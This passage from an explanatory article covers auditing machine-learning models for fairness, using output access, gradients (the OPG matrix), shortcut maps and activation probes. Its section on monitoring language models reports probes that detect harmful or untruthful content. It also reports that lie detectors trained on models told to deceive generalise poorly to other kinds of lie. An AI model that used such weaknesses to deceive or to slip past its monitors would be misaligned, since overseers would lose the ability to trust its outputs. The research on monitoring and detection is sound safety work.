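The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone. The main difficulty is sampling error, and access to the hidden layers doesn't make the sample larger. If a classifier accepts half of each group and the queries are split evenly between the groups, the plain difference between the two acceptance rates has a standard error of 0.50 with four queries and 0.10 with a hundred.

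These results are better than an auditor would typically get in practice. For each combination of resources, the plots show the best test-set result from 64 runs, so a typical run would do worse. An auditor in the field also wouldn't have a collection of 1,155 similar classifiers with known gaps. Goyal and colleagues intend the procedure for researchers who want to inform policy, and do not propose it as an audit in itself.

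In the experiment, more access helped only a little with measuring unequal outcomes. That measurement can't always distinguish a classifier that uses sex directly from one that uses a close proxy, because both can have the same gap. To tell them apart, an auditor has to change inputs or compute gradients. The experiment did not test access to gradients or weights, so we can't tell from it how much they would help with this task.

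Access mattered much more in a second task, where the probe was used to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random manipulated response above a random honest one. With yes-or-no predictions alone, AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance. On average, the logit added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing.

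A model's owner can also supply explanations that mislead an auditor. Honest explanations can make an audit easier, as *XAudit* (2022) found for linear classifiers. It studied anchors, which mark out a region of inputs where the prediction stays the same. Typical anchors greatly reduced the number of queries needed to test whether a classifier was sensitive to a given feature, though in the worst case anchors don't help. An auditor who can't verify the owner's explanations should not rely on them, and should compute the OPG matrix from the deployed model instead of accepting the owner's.

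### How many queries a fairness audit takes

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes an audit that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The regulator sets a tolerance, here a gap of 5 percentage points between men and women. After each query, the auditor computes the ratio between the likelihood of the best explanation with a larger gap and that of the best explanation with a smaller one. The audit ends when this ratio passes a fixed threshold in either direction, or when the auditor runs out of records or uses up the budget of 4,000 queries.

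The audited models were small neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. One set used Californian records from the American Community Survey, and the other used the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark. Statistical parity compares how often the model gives men and women a positive prediction. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people who actually earn that much. The table shows the average number of queries over 20 runs for the larger of the two basic networks.

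| Records and criterion | True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian, statistical parity | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, statistical parity | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Californian, equal opportunity | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329, inconclusive |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751, inconclusive | 2,757, inconclusive | 2,512, inconclusive |

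Large violations are quicker to detect than gaps near the tolerance. On the Adult records, 80% of the equal-opportunity audits that used decisions alone reached no conclusion. Stopping early can also leave a violation undetected. For statistical parity on the Californian records, the sequential audit found the violation in 75% of runs and was inconclusive in the rest, while an audit that always used all 4,000 queries found it every time.

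The savings from using logits need careful interpretation, because audits that use logits test a different quantity, the difference between the groups' average logits. Suppose a third of one group have a logit of −2 and the rest have 1, while a third of the other group have a logit of 2 and the rest have −1. Both averages are zero, but a model that approves people with positive logits would approve two thirds of the first group and one third of the second. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore describe the audits that use scores and logits as proxies for the real test.

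A fairness audit can work with only the system's decisions if it has enough of them. An OPG audit by finite differences needs at least scores or logits, because small changes to an input column rarely change a decision.

### When the attribute has no column

In a credit file, the auditor can name the column for sex or a combination of columns that predicts it. An image has only pixels, and a person's sex may affect thousands of them slightly, in different places depending on how the person stood.

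The method is also harder to apply to text. A language model first converts each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers. The gradient describes the effect of small changes to those numbers, but the changed numbers correspond to no word, much as the slope of a two-valued column describes values that no applicant has. An applicant's sex can also show in a first name, a pronoun or a mention of maternity leave, each with its own numbers. The closest equivalent of switching a column is to rewrite the text with a different name and pronouns and compare the outputs.

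A 2022 study by Judy Gichoya and others found that neural networks can predict a patient's race from several kinds of medical scan in which human experts see no sign of it (cited in Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*). A diagnostic model could therefore use race as a shortcut even when people can't see it in the scan.

Achara and colleagues propose a method called OSCAR that gets around the missing column by training a model to predict the attribute. It compares three models:

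- the model under audit
- a reference model for the same diagnosis, trained on data in which the attribute is balanced
- a model that predicts the attribute itself from the same images.

For each model, the method maps the image areas that matter most to its predictions, divides the maps into regions, and ranks the regions over the whole test set. It then uses a partial correlation to measure how closely the audited model's ranking resembles the attribute model's, after removing what both share with the reference model's ranking.

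One test used chest X-rays with and without pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In the audited model's training set, 4,975 of the 5,000 images with the condition came from women, and 4,975 of the 5,000 without it came from men. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 with one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 with another. It fell as the training data became more balanced.

On faces, where hair colour was the label and sex the shortcut, using the maps to reduce the weight of regions linked to sex raised one network's accuracy in its worst-served group from 21% to 75%. Shuffled maps left it at 21% on average. On X-rays, the same step raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 26% to 30% and lowered the other's from 35% to 33%. Achara and colleagues suggest that the method can't strengthen the right regions because the fluid has no fixed position. The evidence that the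 maps locate a shortcut is therefore much stronger for faces than for X-rays.

OSCAR needs labels for the attribute, roughly aligned images and enough data to train two more models, and an outside auditor may not have these. Achara and colleagues used other kinds of gradient map and did not test the OPG matrix. The diagonal of that matrix, averaged over regions, could replace those maps in the comparison.

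### From pixels to hidden activations

An auditor can also look for the attribute inside the network. A hidden layer turns the input x into a list of activations h(x), and the later layers compute the output from it, so f(x) = g(h(x)). Sex may correspond to a fairly simple direction among the activations even if it has none among the pixels. The OPG matrix for the later layers is

M_h = E[∇g(h)∇g(h)ᵀ],

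and uᵀM_h u is the mean squared slope of the output along a direction u in activation space.

The usual way to find such a direction is to train a small model, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the activations. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about the attribute, but the later layers may not use it.

In the X-ray experiment, a linear probe could tell men from women using the last hidden layer of the biased ResNet50 network, with an AUROC of 0.92. The AUROC was 0.91 for the network trained on balanced data, although that network relied on sex much less. The gap was wider for the other design, InceptionV3, with 0.88 for the biased network and 0.76 for the balanced one. A high probe score is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on an attribute, even if a biased network sometimes encodes the attribute more strongly.

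As a test, Achara and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the biased classifiers' activations. They found no effect on performance, despite other evidence that these models used a shortcut. The networks may have stored the same information along several directions, or used a different direction from the probe's.

A probe's direction can be the wrong one to test. Suppose two activations h₁ and h₂ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within each sex. On average, h₁ is 1 higher for women than for men, and h₂ is 0.9 higher. The best linear probe for sex uses only h₁, because h₂ adds no information about sex once h₁ is known. If the later layers compute g = h₂, the slope of g along the probe's direction (1, 0) is zero, even though the average output is 0.9 higher for women. The slope is 0.67 along the difference between the group averages, which is proportional to (1, 0.9).

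The auditor should therefore measure the slope along both directions. Even a large slope shows only that the output would change if something moved the activations that way. To show that real inputs move them that way, the auditor has to edit images or texts and trace the effect through the activations to the output.

### Monitoring language models

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole and colleagues, 2025) applies recursive feature machines to the activations of language models to detect harmful, toxic and untruthful content. These machines fit a kernel model and reweight its inputs with its own OPG matrix. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* reports that the work appeared in *Science* in February 2026 and covered 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. To find the concept "conspiracy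 theorist", for example, the team would train on the activations from 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 other prompts.

This method takes gradients of the recursive feature machine, which acts as a probe, so the OPG matrix shows which activations predict the concept but not which ones affect what the language model writes. Auditing the language model would require the gradient of its own output, as in M_h above.

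The probes worked well as detectors. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with published weights. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly, with recall, the share of texts that should have been flagged and were. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Harmful | Toxic | Untruthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine, all layers | 0.833 | 0.751 | 0.898 |
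| Recursive feature machine, best single layer | 0.850 | 0.686 | 0.909 |
| Linear regression, all layers | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.906 |
| Llama itself, asked to judge the text | 0.426 | 0.588 | 0.892 |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge the text | 0.127 | 0.544 | 0.899 |

Reading a model's activations detected harmful or toxic content far better than asking a model such as GPT-4o, though GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is a weak judge by current standards. Most of the benefit comes from the activations, since linear regression did about as well as the recursive feature machine. ToxicChat-T5-Large, a model built for the toxicity benchmark, scored slightly higher on that benchmark, at 0.772.

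*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses the same kind of probe to look for motivated reasoning before and after a language model writes its chain of thought. It uses the recursive feature machine because that probe isn't limited to linear patterns.

The small number of examples may be a weakness. For linear recursive feature machines, Cheng and colleagues derive an error of order √(m/n) for m inputs and n samples. One layer of the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 4,096 activations, so with 200 prompts √(m/n) is about 4.5, far too large to guarantee anything about the matrix. The probes can still predict well because many directions may separate 200 prompts, which is also a reason not to read much into the particular direction a probe finds.

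A third experiment by Goyal and colleagues shows that a probe's performance can drop when conditions change. They trained neural-network probes to detect lies by four language models that had been instructed to deceive. With all the data and full access to the hidden layers, the average AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.67 on other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge of an answer to a user with harmful intentions, and more training data often made it worse. The probes may have been partly detecting the instruction to lie.

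Beaglehole and colleagues also distinguish the direction that best detects a concept from the direction that changes a model's behaviour. The two can differ even when a linear rule is enough for both detecting the concept and changing the behaviour. In their experiments the same directions often worked for both, and they say that why this happens is a fundamental open question.

### What audit rules ask for

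New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit comparing how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. A gradient audit would not produce those rates. An employer could use one to find out which inputs cause a difference between groups, but would still need the audit that the law requires.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues say that the European Union's AI Act and local bias-audit laws require statistical evidence of compliance, and they take this to mean measures such as statistical parity and equal opportunity. An OPG matrix is also statistical but contains no approval rates, and none of the rules that they or Goyal and colleagues discuss sets a limit on a slope.

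Other audit duties concern different systems. As of late November 2026, Goyal and colleagues' list of laws that call for audits or related assessments also includes the EU's Digital Services Act and a Californian law on children's safety with companion chatbots, which the governor signed on 10 September. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, would require audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI. For a chatbot or a general-purpose model, it seldom matters much whether the output depends on one input column.

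American lending law is the closest legal match for what a gradient audit measures, now that Regulation B no longer counts discriminatory effects alone as a violation. A change in an applicant's score when the sex column is switched is direct evidence that the model uses sex. But most lenders already leave such columns out, so the change in score will usually be zero.

The regulation's treatment of proxies now depends on intent. A gradient audit with group labels can help identify a proxy, but an investigator would need the lender's development records to find out why it is in the model.
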